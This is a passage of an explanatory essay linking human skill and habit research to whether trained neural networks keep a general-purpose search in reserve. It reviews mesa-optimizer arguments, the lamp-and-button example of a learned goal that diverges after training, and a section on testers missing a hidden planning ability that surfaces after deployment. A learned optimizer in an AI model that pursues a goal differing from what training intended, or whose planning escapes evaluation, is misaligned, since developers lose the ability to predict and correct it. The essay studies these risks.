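A flight simulator removes much of this ambiguity, because the experimenter decides what goes wrong and when, and there is an established procedure for handling it. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment published in 2013 by Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on three emergencies that pilots regularly practice. These were a sudden change of wind near the ground, an engine failure during takeoff, and an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

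The pilots responded well and similarly to emergencies presented as in training, but when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more. They had just carried out the procedures, so the failure was not simply a lack of knowledge.

In a typical training session, pilots know roughly what will happen and may even know the order, so they can prepare their responses in advance. On a real flight, a pilot who thinks the aircraft is climbing normally first has to recognize that it is stalling. Changing one's understanding of a situation takes effort, and stress makes it harder. A pilot who can't do it may become confused or settle on a new explanation that is also wrong. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

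A pilot facing an unexpected stall probably realizes very quickly that something is wrong, but may not connect this with the right procedure, because practice tied the procedure to the cues of a training session. Deliberate control would then have to make the connection in a few seconds, under stress, so the problem is more than a failure to switch it on.

If so, less predictable training should help more. In a later simulator experiment, pilots who had practiced with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in a surprise test than pilots who had practiced the same skills predictably, although the two groups did equally well on familiar problems. The result loosely resembles Bouton's finding that rats kept acting in a goal-directed way when their rewards were uncertain. Whether a skill stays flexible may depend on how varied the practice was as well as how long it lasted.

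### A good solution that hides a better one

Pilots in an emergency know that they have a problem, but experts can also go wrong when a familiar approach seems to be working. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, trace this research to an experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. He asked people to measure out 100 units of water using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems like this, he gave them jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The same method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but many people didn't see that they could simply fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3.

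Luchins's volunteers had learned their method only minutes before. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested whether the same thing happens to experts in their own field. The researchers gave strong chess players a position with two ways to win. One was a smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which the king can't escape because its own pieces surround it. The other was less familiar but took fewer moves. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2014) reports that players had been told to reach checkmate as quickly as possible, but once they saw the smothered mate they seemed unable to find the faster win. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players found the faster win.

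The second position shows that the players had the ability to find the better solution, but the familiar idea prevented them from using that ability. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that players' eyes kept returning to parts of the board that mattered for the first idea, even when the players believed they were looking for alternatives.

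Novelty, conflict and error, the usual signals for deliberate control, would not have helped much here. The smothered mate was familiar and caused no error, and if no other move came to mind, it had nothing to conflict with. Deliberate control was probably already engaged, since the instruction to win quickly did make players look further. Control failed because the familiar idea also influenced the search. Mittenbühler and colleagues found that people use learned habits while planning, which suggests how this might happen in other tasks.

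In *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet), when a familiar solution was present, chess players performed at about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The best players were the least affected, which counts against the idea that more practice inevitably makes people more rigid. But stronger players may know more of the alternatives and have less need to search for them, so the result doesn't show that they are better at solving unfamiliar problems in general.

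### When attention disrupts a skill

Deliberate control can also return when an expert would do better without it. Norman and Shallice predicted that it would make a fluent movement slow and jerky, and typing is a clear example. In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009), Logan and Crump showed skilled typists a word with a cue to type either all of it or only the letters that belong to one hand. Typists who had to think about their hands became much slower and made more errors, even when all the letters of the word belonged to the chosen hand.

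When the researchers marked the same letters with a color instead, typists could select them without this disruption, so the difficulty did not come from typing only part of a word. The color is visible in the text, where the outer loop normally gets its information. The inner loop controls which hand types a letter, and the outer loop has to monitor each keystroke and slow typing down to use that information. Since the typists were paying attention in both cases, the harm seems to come from directing attention to the wrong level of the skill.

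Pressure may have a similar effect. In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested two explanations for why people "choke", or perform worse than usual when a lot is at stake. Pressure might distract people from the task, or it might make them attend too closely to movements that run better without attention. Beilock and Carr taught 54 novices to putt a golf ball. One group practiced normally. Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes a second group, which practiced while listening to recorded words and repeating a particular one. A third practiced in front of a video camera, and Scientific American reports that its members expected a golf professional to review the recording.

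If pressure harms performance by distracting people, the second group should have coped best, because they were used to being distracted; if it does so by making people self-conscious, the third group should have coped best. Only the third group putted as well under pressure as without it, which supports the second explanation. But being filmed for an expert is also a form of pressure, so the third group may simply have become used to being judged, which could have helped them under either explanation. The participants were also novices who had practiced for a short time, so the results apply better to recently learned skills than to those of professional golfers.

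Pressure affects tasks differently when people have not yet made them automatic. In later experiments with mental arithmetic, it lowered performance only on difficult problems that people had not practiced much. These problems require people to hold intermediate results in mind, so distraction is the more likely explanation. The same stressful situation could therefore harm an expert's performance both by drawing her attention to movements that need none and by leaving less attention for the unfamiliar part of the problem.

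### Whether experts ever give up control

In *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016), Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argue that deliberate, higher-level control contributes to almost all skilled action. They reject the assumption behind all of this, that experts normally work automatically and sometimes switch to deliberate control. In their account, practice frees higher-level control from the details of movement, but it still handles strategy, meaning what the person is trying to do and how the situation is developing. It also does more as conditions become harder. If they are right, higher-level control is already active when an expert meets a problem, so little of it has to return.

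According to Patient Safety Solutions, most of the surgeons objected to the suggestion that they worked on autopilot. They said they always monitored the situation in the background and became more alert at certain times. Moulton and colleagues also concluded that automatic behavior can be attentive, as in fine-tuning, or inattentive, as in drifting. The two-loop account of typing is consistent with this, since a typist keeps choosing or reading words while the inner loop handles the keys.

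Surgeons are not the best judges of whether they were on autopilot, because they are least likely to remember the periods when they paid least attention. The surgeons who described constant monitoring also acknowledged that it sometimes fails, and these lapses count against the strong claim that control is never absent. A driver who can't recall which traffic lights were red may have been monitoring the road in some minimal sense, but not well enough to plan a detour or remember that it was Saturday.

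Christensen and colleagues also have to explain why experts can often do a second task without performing worse, and why expert golfers remember less than novices about individual putts. Both findings suggest that experts pay little attention to what they are doing. Christensen and colleagues think a short putt on a laboratory carpet calls for hardly any strategy, so a golfer can spare the attention and has little worth remembering. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test, because its defenders can always say the task was too easy when an expert seems inattentive.

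Varying the difficulty of a familiar task could test this. Suppose experienced drivers who have often driven in rain do a demanding memory task while driving on a road they know well, first when it is empty and then in heavy rain. The rain makes driving harder, but the route is the same and no error has occurred. If higher-level control does more as conditions get harder, the memory task should interfere with their driving much more in the rain. If the routine runs by itself until something is unfamiliar or goes wrong, the interference should increase only slightly.

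## Arguments about whether training leaves a general optimizer in reserve

People who have practiced a skill for years seem to keep the ability to think through a new problem, although nothing may prompt them to do it at the right moment. A trained neural network might have a similar ability. Stated exactly, the reserve hypothesis is that a network answers familiar inputs from stored responses and also contains a general-purpose search, which runs mainly when those responses don't fit:

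$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}R(x) & \text{if a stored response fits } x\\[2pt] S(x,g) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $R(x)$ is the stored response, and $S(x,g)$ is the result of searching for a way to achieve the goal $g$.

The claim that training leaves a general optimizer in reserve is stronger than the claim that a network can search, because a network could search on every input and hold nothing in reserve. It also goes beyond saying that a network copes with unfamiliar inputs, because a stored response can carry over to similar cases without any search. Most of the published arguments concern only whether training produces search, so applying them to a reserve requires a further inference.

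The closest published version is Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation*, which describes a hypothetical agent that starts with many heuristics, simple rules linking a situation to an action. Training then adds a general-purpose search. The heuristics pass problems to the search, so the agent can adapt to unfamiliar circumstances without waiting for further training. They can also steer the search away from some plans or override its result, much as a person steps back from sudden danger without thinking. But Ruthenis assumes that training has produced the search, and does not expect it to stay in reserve. As the search improves, it infers what the heuristics are for and gradually takes over from them.

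### Why varied training might produce search

A good response can come from work done during training or from work the network does when it receives an input. For tic-tac-toe, training can do all the work, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues argue that relying on training alone becomes impractical when most situations are new, because training has to prepare for all of them, while a search run on each input has to solve only the current one.

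They measure the work in bits, where one bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, and there are $N$ kinds of situation that each need a completely different response. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$ bits of training. The rest is divided among the $N$ situations, so the best $x$ is the one that maximizes

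$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

As an example with invented numbers, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 5, and stored responses supply another 97.5 bits in each situation. With 50 kinds, the best $x$ is 25, and stored responses supply only 7.5 bits in each. More variety therefore favors relying more on search and less on stored responses.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It also adds the two contributions together in every situation, so it supports a search that always runs rather than one held in reserve. To produce a reserve, the model would have to assume that some situations are much more common than others, which Hubinger and colleagues don't do. Training could then produce accurate stored responses for the common situations and leave thousands of rare ones to the search.

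Search can also be a compact way to store a skill. Listing the turns on a maze route with 10,000 two-way forks takes about 10,000 bits, and a program that can solve any maze may be shorter. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a training method that favors short programs strongly enough might therefore produce a general maze solver, even if it used only one maze. They add that a network trained to predict people has to model how people plan, and might reuse the same machinery for its own planning.

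They also give reasons why search might not appear. A penalty on computing time favors stored responses over search. Most training methods improve a network in small steps, and part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than none, in which case training would never produce a complete one.

johnswentworth, the online name of John Wentworth, answers the worry that search is too slow. A good search doesn't try out whole plans one by one. It uses heuristics to decide where to look, and it can generate these by temporarily ignoring some of the constraints. Without its walls, for example, a maze has an easy solution, which is a straight line to the exit. The length of that line is a useful guide to which passage to explore first, and it works for any start and destination in the maze. Wentworth also argues that solving a problem by dividing it into smaller ones favors a search that can accept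 many different goals, since each smaller problem has its own.

In a comment on the post, Ruthenis added that agents often face problems they have never met before and so could not have memorized, and that failure can be fatal. Wentworth agreed that the post had left out this important point. Ruthenis compared this situation to training a network on examples that never repeat.

The comparison is only partly convincing. An animal that can't solve a new problem may leave no offspring, but when a network fails after training, its parameters stay the same. So only the problems that appear in training push the network toward generality, and these may be new in detail but so similar to earlier ones that a stored response is good enough.

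### Why training might favor heuristics instead

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that search uses too much computation. With gradient descent, the usual training method, the amount of computation the network can do is fixed in advance. In Vendrov's example, the network is limited to 50 steps in a row, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation it uses to compare possible answers is unavailable for a better stored response.

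Vendrov thinks the argument from compactness rests on confusing gradient descent with human programmers, who like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. A very short program can perform terribly. For example, a few lines of code can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, but a list of 30 different items would need more than $10^{32}$ shuffles on average.

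Vendrov argued that gradient descent favors small parameter values, which is not the same as favoring short programs. As evidence, Vendrov noted that people could shrink a large language model only about twofold before its performance dropped sharply, which suggests that most of its parameters were in use. This evidence is weaker now, because developers have since trained much smaller models that match the large ones of 2022. Based on some unfinished mathematics, Lucius Bushnaq replied at the time that the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent.

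Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving randomly generated mazes, and later moved substantially toward Wentworth's view. Vendrov thought that the ability of a search to generate its own heuristics was a strong reason to expect search. Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness, and thought that dividing problems into smaller ones favors search only in recurrent networks, which can feed their activity back through the same connections. Transformers, the standard design for language models, do not do this within a single pass from input to output.

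Part of this dispute is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best, while Wentworth includes any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might look for a free hour in her calendar and then choose a store near where she will be then. This is search in Wentworth's sense but hardly in Vendrov's, because she compares very few plans. The reserve hypothesis needs only Wentworth's sense, so showing that comparing thousands of candidates is wasteful does not refute it.

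A network might also have no distinct search procedure, only a large collection of refined heuristics that include some elements of search. A chess grandmaster with one second to move can't analyze many continuations. The move comes from heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis, so it resembles the result of a search even though the player searched very little. A network that can't easily repeat the same step many times may work similarly. If so, a language model would probably use different internal circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, although one search algorithm could handle both. Unfamiliar inputs would then activate a different mixture of heuristics, some more like search than others, rather than a separate reserve.

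### Computing an answer or recalling one

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, separates two ways of arriving at a good answer. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each problem when it meets it. In simplified notation, it finds

$$z^*(x)=\arg\max_z\,U(z,x)$$

where $U(z,x)$ is how good the answer $z$ is for the problem $x$. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to answers in advance, using examples of problems $x_i$ and good answers $z_i$:

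$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i),\,z_i\big)$$

$L$ measures how far the mapping's answer is from the good one, and $\phi$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. When a new problem arrives, the system just calculates $f_{\phi^*}(x)$. "Amortized" means that the computation used for learning is spread over many later uses. Suppose a direct search takes 10 seconds per problem, while the mapping takes a million seconds to learn and a hundredth of a second to use. After about 100,000 problems, the mapping has taken less total time than direct search would have.

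The two kinds of optimizer should behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, and it may choose a move unlike any it has made before. A program that has only learned a mapping from positions to moves needs millions of games to train on, and in an unfamiliar position it will tend to choose moves like those that worked in training.

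The reserve hypothesis, in these terms, is that a direct optimizer has formed inside an amortized one and runs mainly on unfamiliar problems. Millidge thinks this is possible but hard in a transformer, because a search needs many repeated steps and a single pass has a fixed number. However, it is unclear how much repetition a useful search needs, and a network can get more steps by writing intermediate results and reading them back, as language models do when they reason in text. The obstacle is smaller for recurrent networks, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents one trained on the puzzle game Sokoban as a real example of a learned optimizer with goals.

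Millidge writes that people shift between the two methods as needed, while AI systems designed to combine them usually do so in a fixed way. For example, a program may use a learned mapping to suggest moves and then search among them every time, so its general search isn't held in reserve.

### Where the comparison with the brain is weak

The brain's control regions stay in use even when one skill no longer requires them. The driver may not have planned her route to work for years, but she has planned meals, meetings and holidays, and the same frontoparietal regions are active across many such tasks. In a neural network, however, gradient descent preserves a search procedure only if it helps with the current training examples. If stored responses come to handle all of those examples, the procedure could slowly decay or be overwritten by something more useful.

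Researchers have seen networks lose other abilities in this way. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports that a language model forgot less, and its outputs stayed closer to the original model's, when it kept part of what it learned about a new task in its input text instead of in its parameters. The claim that a rarely used search would also be lost is an inference, and it depends on the training data. A model trained on mathematics, programming and travel planning might use one general procedure for all three, and that regular use would protect it, much as daily life protects the driver's.

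People also learn while dealing with a problem. A driver who finds a good detour on Monday will remember it on Tuesday, and after a few weeks it becomes routine. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that a frontier model's parameters are fixed once it is deployed. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up stored notes. The model would therefore have to search for a solution again each time a problem came up, unless the earlier solution was in its notes or its current input. But a procedure that survived until deployment couldn't then fade through disuse.

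This difference may not last. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models that keep updating their parameters may arrive sooner than most people assume, and that much alignment research takes fixed parameters for granted. Such a model could turn searches into stored responses, as people do. It could also lose the ability to search after its developers had tested the model.

Deliberate control takes effort and attention, so people have good reason to save it for when they need it. A standard transformer, however, does about the same amount of computation in every pass, whatever the input. Leaving an internal search idle would save it no time, so there would be little pressure to keep the search in reserve. Such pressure is more plausible when a model can vary how much text it writes before answering, because writing more text takes more computation.

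A reserve would also need a trigger. In people, possible triggers include response conflict, surprise and the expected benefit of effort, but all of them can miss a strong habit that is wrong. In a network, training would shape the trigger to start the search on the kinds of input where stored responses had failed before, and a new kind of input might not resemble any of those. This is an inference, but it suggests that the trigger could fail in the situations the reserve is supposed to cover.

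Finally, deliberate control in people doesn't have to be a search for the best way to reach one fixed objective. Norman and Shallice's supervisor only biases a competition between routines. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh possible goals before choosing one, then value things mainly by how they affect progress toward it. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no universal scale of value and compare options by standards that depend on their current goals and state. Even when people plan, they may not search widely. Morris and colleagues propose that people use remembered values to narrow the options to a few, then choose among those by planning, which is efficient but can miss the best option in an unusual situation.

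Hubinger and colleagues use people as an example of optimizers that evolution produced and whose goals differ from reproductive success. The example shows that selection can produce flexible planners, but it is poor evidence that a trained network would contain an optimizer with a single stable goal. If anything, people are closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search, which can work toward whatever goal it receives.

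### What each possibility would mean for safety

Training judges a network by its outputs, so if the network does have such a reserve, the search's goal only has to produce good results on the training examples. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats this argument and applies it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a lamp that can only be turned on by a button, which always works after ten seconds. A system whose goal is to have light and a system whose goal is to press buttons will behave identically. If the bulb later burns out, the second system will keep pressing.

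The problem should be worse for a search that seldom ran in training, although this is again an inference. If the search determined the output on only 1,000 of a million examples, any goal that gave acceptable results on those 1,000 could survive training. But a search with so little training might also be bad at achieving its goal, while one that ran often would be more capable and its goal would have been tested more. A reserve is most worrying if the search became capable on ordinary problems and then met a situation where pursuing its goal had results unlike those in training.

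In Ruthenis's model, heuristics supply the search's goal at first, so a misplaced heuristic could point a capable search at the wrong problem. But if the goal is a separate input to the search, researchers might be able to find and change it.

If there is no reserve, failures on unfamiliar inputs should look like misapplied habits. The network would do what had worked in a similar-looking case, as the driver does when she turns toward the office on Saturday. Millidge expects such networks to be safer, because their behavior should stay close to what they did before and improve predictably with scale. Vendrov suspects that a search is more likely than a collection of heuristics to fail catastrophically when conditions change. Still, a habit can do serious damage if the system controls something important. Millidge also warns that developers could overestimate a network's safety if they assume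 it has only habits when it has a hidden search.

If a reserve exists but its trigger is unreliable, testers can both underestimate and overestimate the same system. They might try hundreds of strange inputs, see only clumsy habits, and conclude that the network can't plan. A slightly different input after deployment could then trigger planning. Testers might also see the network solve several new problems and rely on it to notice the next one, which it could then miss.

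Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail by dividing their errors into a consistent part and a variable part:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has an incoherence of 0, while one that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has an incoherence of 1. In reasoning models from mid-2025, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer step by step. As model size increased, the ability to target the right objective improved faster than the ability to pursue it reliably. The researchers argue that transformers need training to act as optimizers, and that future AI failures may look more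 like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

The conclusion is disputed. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this technical definition of incoherence differs from the word's ordinary meaning. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the matter. The main experiment groups questions by how long models reasoned about them, and questions that take longer are probably also harder.

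The measure also can't distinguish a misapplied habit from a search for the wrong goal, because both can produce the same wrong answer every time. A better test would change one part of the situation and check whether behavior adjusts, as outcome devaluation does in rats. For the system that learned to find red doors and now heads for a red object that isn't a door, experimenters could move the walls so that its usual turns no longer lead to the object. If it keeps making those turns, it is probably following a habit. If it finds a new way to the object each time, it is more likely to be searching. A mapping learned from enough different mazes might do the same, so experimenters would also have to examine what the network computes internally.

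## Experiments on small trained networks

A network can hold a general procedure in reserve only if it finishes training with at least two ways of answering. Small networks are well suited to the search for these because researchers can choose all the training data, save copies of the network as it learns, and examine what it computes.

Most of these experiments compare in-context learning, in which a network works out the answer from examples in its current input, with in-weights learning, in which it answers from associations stored in its parameters during training. The difference resembles that between a driver who follows a map and one who knows the way by heart.

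In-context learning is more general because it can work on items the network has never seen. It is still much narrower than general-purpose search, and often amounts to finding a matching example and copying its label. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found that small transformers trained to classify from context behave much like a step of gradient descent, which links in-context learning to learned optimizers.

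### Telling context from memory

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled pictures, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label of a matching picture or memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters.

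Both methods give the right answer during training, so the researchers needed special test inputs to tell them apart. For the context test, they used only two characters and labeled them 0 and 1 at random for each input. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right 50% of the time. For the memory test, they left out every picture of the character in question, so there was no matching label to copy.

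An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Accuracy on the context test rose and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. The training loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the correct ones, kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have known that the network was losing its ability to learn in context.

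The network never needed its memory for this task, because every training input contained the answer. In-context learning faded anyway, so training may not preserve a general strategy even if it still works. Deeper networks did not keep it longer. It faded more slowly when there were more characters to learn, or when a few characters were common and many were rare, as with words in a language. A penalty on large parameters prevented the fading for as long as the researchers trained the network, but the network memorized little or nothing. The only way they found to get both strategies in one network was to stop training at the right time.

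### What replaces in-context learning

A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), used a two-layer transformer small enough to analyze part by part. It learned 12,800 characters, with only two labeled pictures in each input. The researchers also added tests for more strategies. In the table, characters A, B and C had the labels 24, 25 and 26 during training, and the network must label a new picture of A.

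| Test | Labeled pictures in the input | Answer from context | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | No use |
| No match | B = 25, C = 26 | None | 24 |
| Right label, wrong picture | B = 24, C = 26 | None | 24 |
| Swapped labels | A = 25, B = 24 | 25 | 24 |

With swapped labels, the network at first mostly gave the answer from context, and by the end of training it gave the one from memory. By then it had learned a hybrid strategy of using memory to recognize the right label among those in the input and then copying it. When the right label appeared next to the wrong picture, the network was correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did barely better than chance when the input contained no match, so it had not simply memorized the labels.

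The two strategies use some of the same mechanisms. For in-context learning, the first layer links each label to the picture before it, and the second layer finds the label whose picture matches the new one. In the hybrid, the first layer processes each label by itself, and the second layer finds the label that belongs to the new picture. The second layer hardly changes. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier copies of the network with the one from the end of training, most of those copies behaved as they had before.

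Part of the general strategy therefore remains after the network loses the rest. This part helps with relearning. A new network given the finished second layer quickly learned a task that only context could solve, while one without it struggled. But the second layer can't do the task alone. The researchers also trained networks on inputs that only the hybrid could solve, then switched them to inputs that allowed either strategy. In-context learning did not appear if the hybrid had fully formed by the time of the switch.

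In-context learning showed no sign of fading when the data were changed so that one of the labeled pictures was identical to the new one, instead of another drawing of the same character. The researchers think in-context learning develops faster than the hybrid but normally loses out because matching different drawings is harder than recognizing a fixed label. If in-context learning works equally well, the hybrid has no advantage that would let it take over.

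### How task diversity affects the general solution

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how the number of training tasks affects how long a general solution lasts. In one experiment, a network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Suppose it was trained on only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. It is then given 100 draws from a new urn, 60 of them red. A memorizing solution treats the new urn as the first one and gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red, while a general solution uses the proportion of red balls drawn and gives about 60%.

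Networks trained on few urns soon memorized them, and networks trained on many urns used the general solution. With a number in between, they started with the general solution and later switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the output as a mixture of the memorizing prediction $M$ and the general prediction $G$. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{output}=w\,M+(1-w)\,G,\qquad w=\sigma\big(\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K\big)$$

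where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much better memorizing does on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is. The function $\sigma$ is S-shaped and keeps $w$ between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Early in training, complexity matters most and the simpler, general solution has more weight. As $N$ grows, the better fit of the memorizing solution wins.

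The switch happens when the two terms inside the brackets are equal. More tasks delay it by raising $\Delta K$, because there is more to memorize, and by lowering $\Delta L$, because a long list of tasks covers the possibilities almost as well as a general rule. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling $\Delta K$ makes the switch take four times as long, and halving $\Delta L$ as well makes it take 16 times as long. This is why the general solution's lifetime grows faster than the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the general solution might last indefinitely, although in the urn experiment the networks kept moving slowly toward memorizing even when there were many urns.

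With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely. In a regression task, for example, it explained 97% of the variation on average. The researchers tested this fit on sequences from the training tasks and have not yet extended it to new ones.

The formula also does not describe a reserve, because the weight $w$ depends on how the network was trained and not on the present input. A network halfway through the switch would mix both solutions on every urn instead of using the general one only for unfamiliar urns.

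### Context for rare items, memory for common ones

A theory by Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, comes closer to the reserve hypothesis, because it lets the choice depend on the input:

$$f(x)=a(x)\,g(x)+\big(1-a(x)\big)\,h(x)$$

Here $g$ answers from memory, $h$ answers from context, and $a(x)$ is a gate that learns to favor whichever makes smaller errors on input $x$. Memory improves with the number of examples $n$ of an item. With $c$ possible labels, its avoidable error is roughly

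$$\frac{c-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

With ten labels, this is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. Answering from context does not improve in the same way, because irrelevant examples in the input always cause some error. If that error were 0.1, the gate would use context for an item with 100 examples and memory for one with 1,000. With more training, the rare item would also reach 1,000 examples, and the gate would switch to memory for it too.

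Chan and colleagues found this pattern in a small transformer that learned ten classes, five of which made up 90% of the data. In-context learning faded first for the common classes, so for a while the network answered those from memory and the rare ones from context. With enough data, it stopped using context for the rare classes too. This happened later when there were 95 rare classes instead of five, and it never happened when the inputs were very noisy, because the network's memory didn't become accurate enough.

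This network had something like a reserve, but only temporarily. The theory also leaves open what happens with an entirely new input, because the gate learns its setting for each input from earlier errors on that input.

The researchers found a related effect in Gemini Nano 1, a small language model from Google. They trained it further on eight questions about where people live, then used prompts in which one of these people lived in an imaginary city. The original model always answered with that city, but the retrained model sometimes gave its memorized answer, much like the driver who took the wrong turn on Saturday.

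Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tried to make such a reserve last. They distinguish two kinds of in-context learning by their reliance on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model learns during training to represent each token (a word or part of a word). Structural in-context learning works even when a token's embedding is random, just as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing what it means. Conditional in-context learning also uses the rest of the input but depends on embeddings the model has already learned.

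Anand and colleagues tested several language models saved at different stages of training. They put random embeddings into sentences like "The dog is happy" and checked whether the models' internal activity still distinguished the noun from the adjective. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. In small networks trained on an artificial version of the task, this structural ability also vanished, while the conditional one usually remained. The penalty on large parameters that had worked for Singh and colleagues did not preserve the structural ability.

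Regular forgetting did preserve the network's ability to use context. The researchers replaced all the embeddings with random ones every 1,000 steps, so the network could never rely on them for long. It became almost perfect on tokens it had never seen, but it could no longer store useful information about common ones. When they reset the embeddings only during the first part of training, the network used memory for common tokens and context for rare and unseen ones.

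Of these experiments, this one fits the reserve hypothesis best, because the network uses its general strategy mainly on unfamiliar inputs. But ordinary training did not produce this behavior, and the strategy was to read the structure of a short sequence rather than to search for a way to reach a goal. The method resembles the unpredictable practice that helped pilots in surprise emergencies, because both make it harder to rely on a fixed response.

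### Planning in Sokoban

Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban involve something closer to search. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have trained recurrent networks on 900,000 levels, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for each move. They gave the networks no planning procedure or model of the game.

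Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network using probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first proved to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the network's behavior by changing the plan in its internal activity.

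In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead on difficult levels. The network's plans became longer and more accurate with more computing time. Making it wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and extra time helped most on levels with long solutions.

Even when it wasn't made to wait, the network sometimes gained time by walking in a circle without touching a box, though it lost points for every step. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level. The network's plan was usually worse at the start of a circle than at comparable moments, and it improved faster during the circle. Forcing the network to wait six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. New networks trained with the option to stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving, replaced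 many of the circles with standing still.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how the network makes a plan. Its internal activity includes 96 grids, each with a value for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high value means that a box or the player will move from that square in a certain direction. The network fills in these grids as follows:

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
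2. In each round of computation, it extends these paths by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers erased what the 59 grids had carried over from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced the number solved by 10.5%. On this account, a path grows only a few squares per round, which explains why a longer corridor takes more time to plan. It also explains why the network tends to choose short routes, since a short path usually connects first.

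Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network gives each plan a value and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The later work shows that two paths can be active at once and compete, which is at least similar to search. But the goal of getting boxes onto targets is built in, so this isn't general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense.

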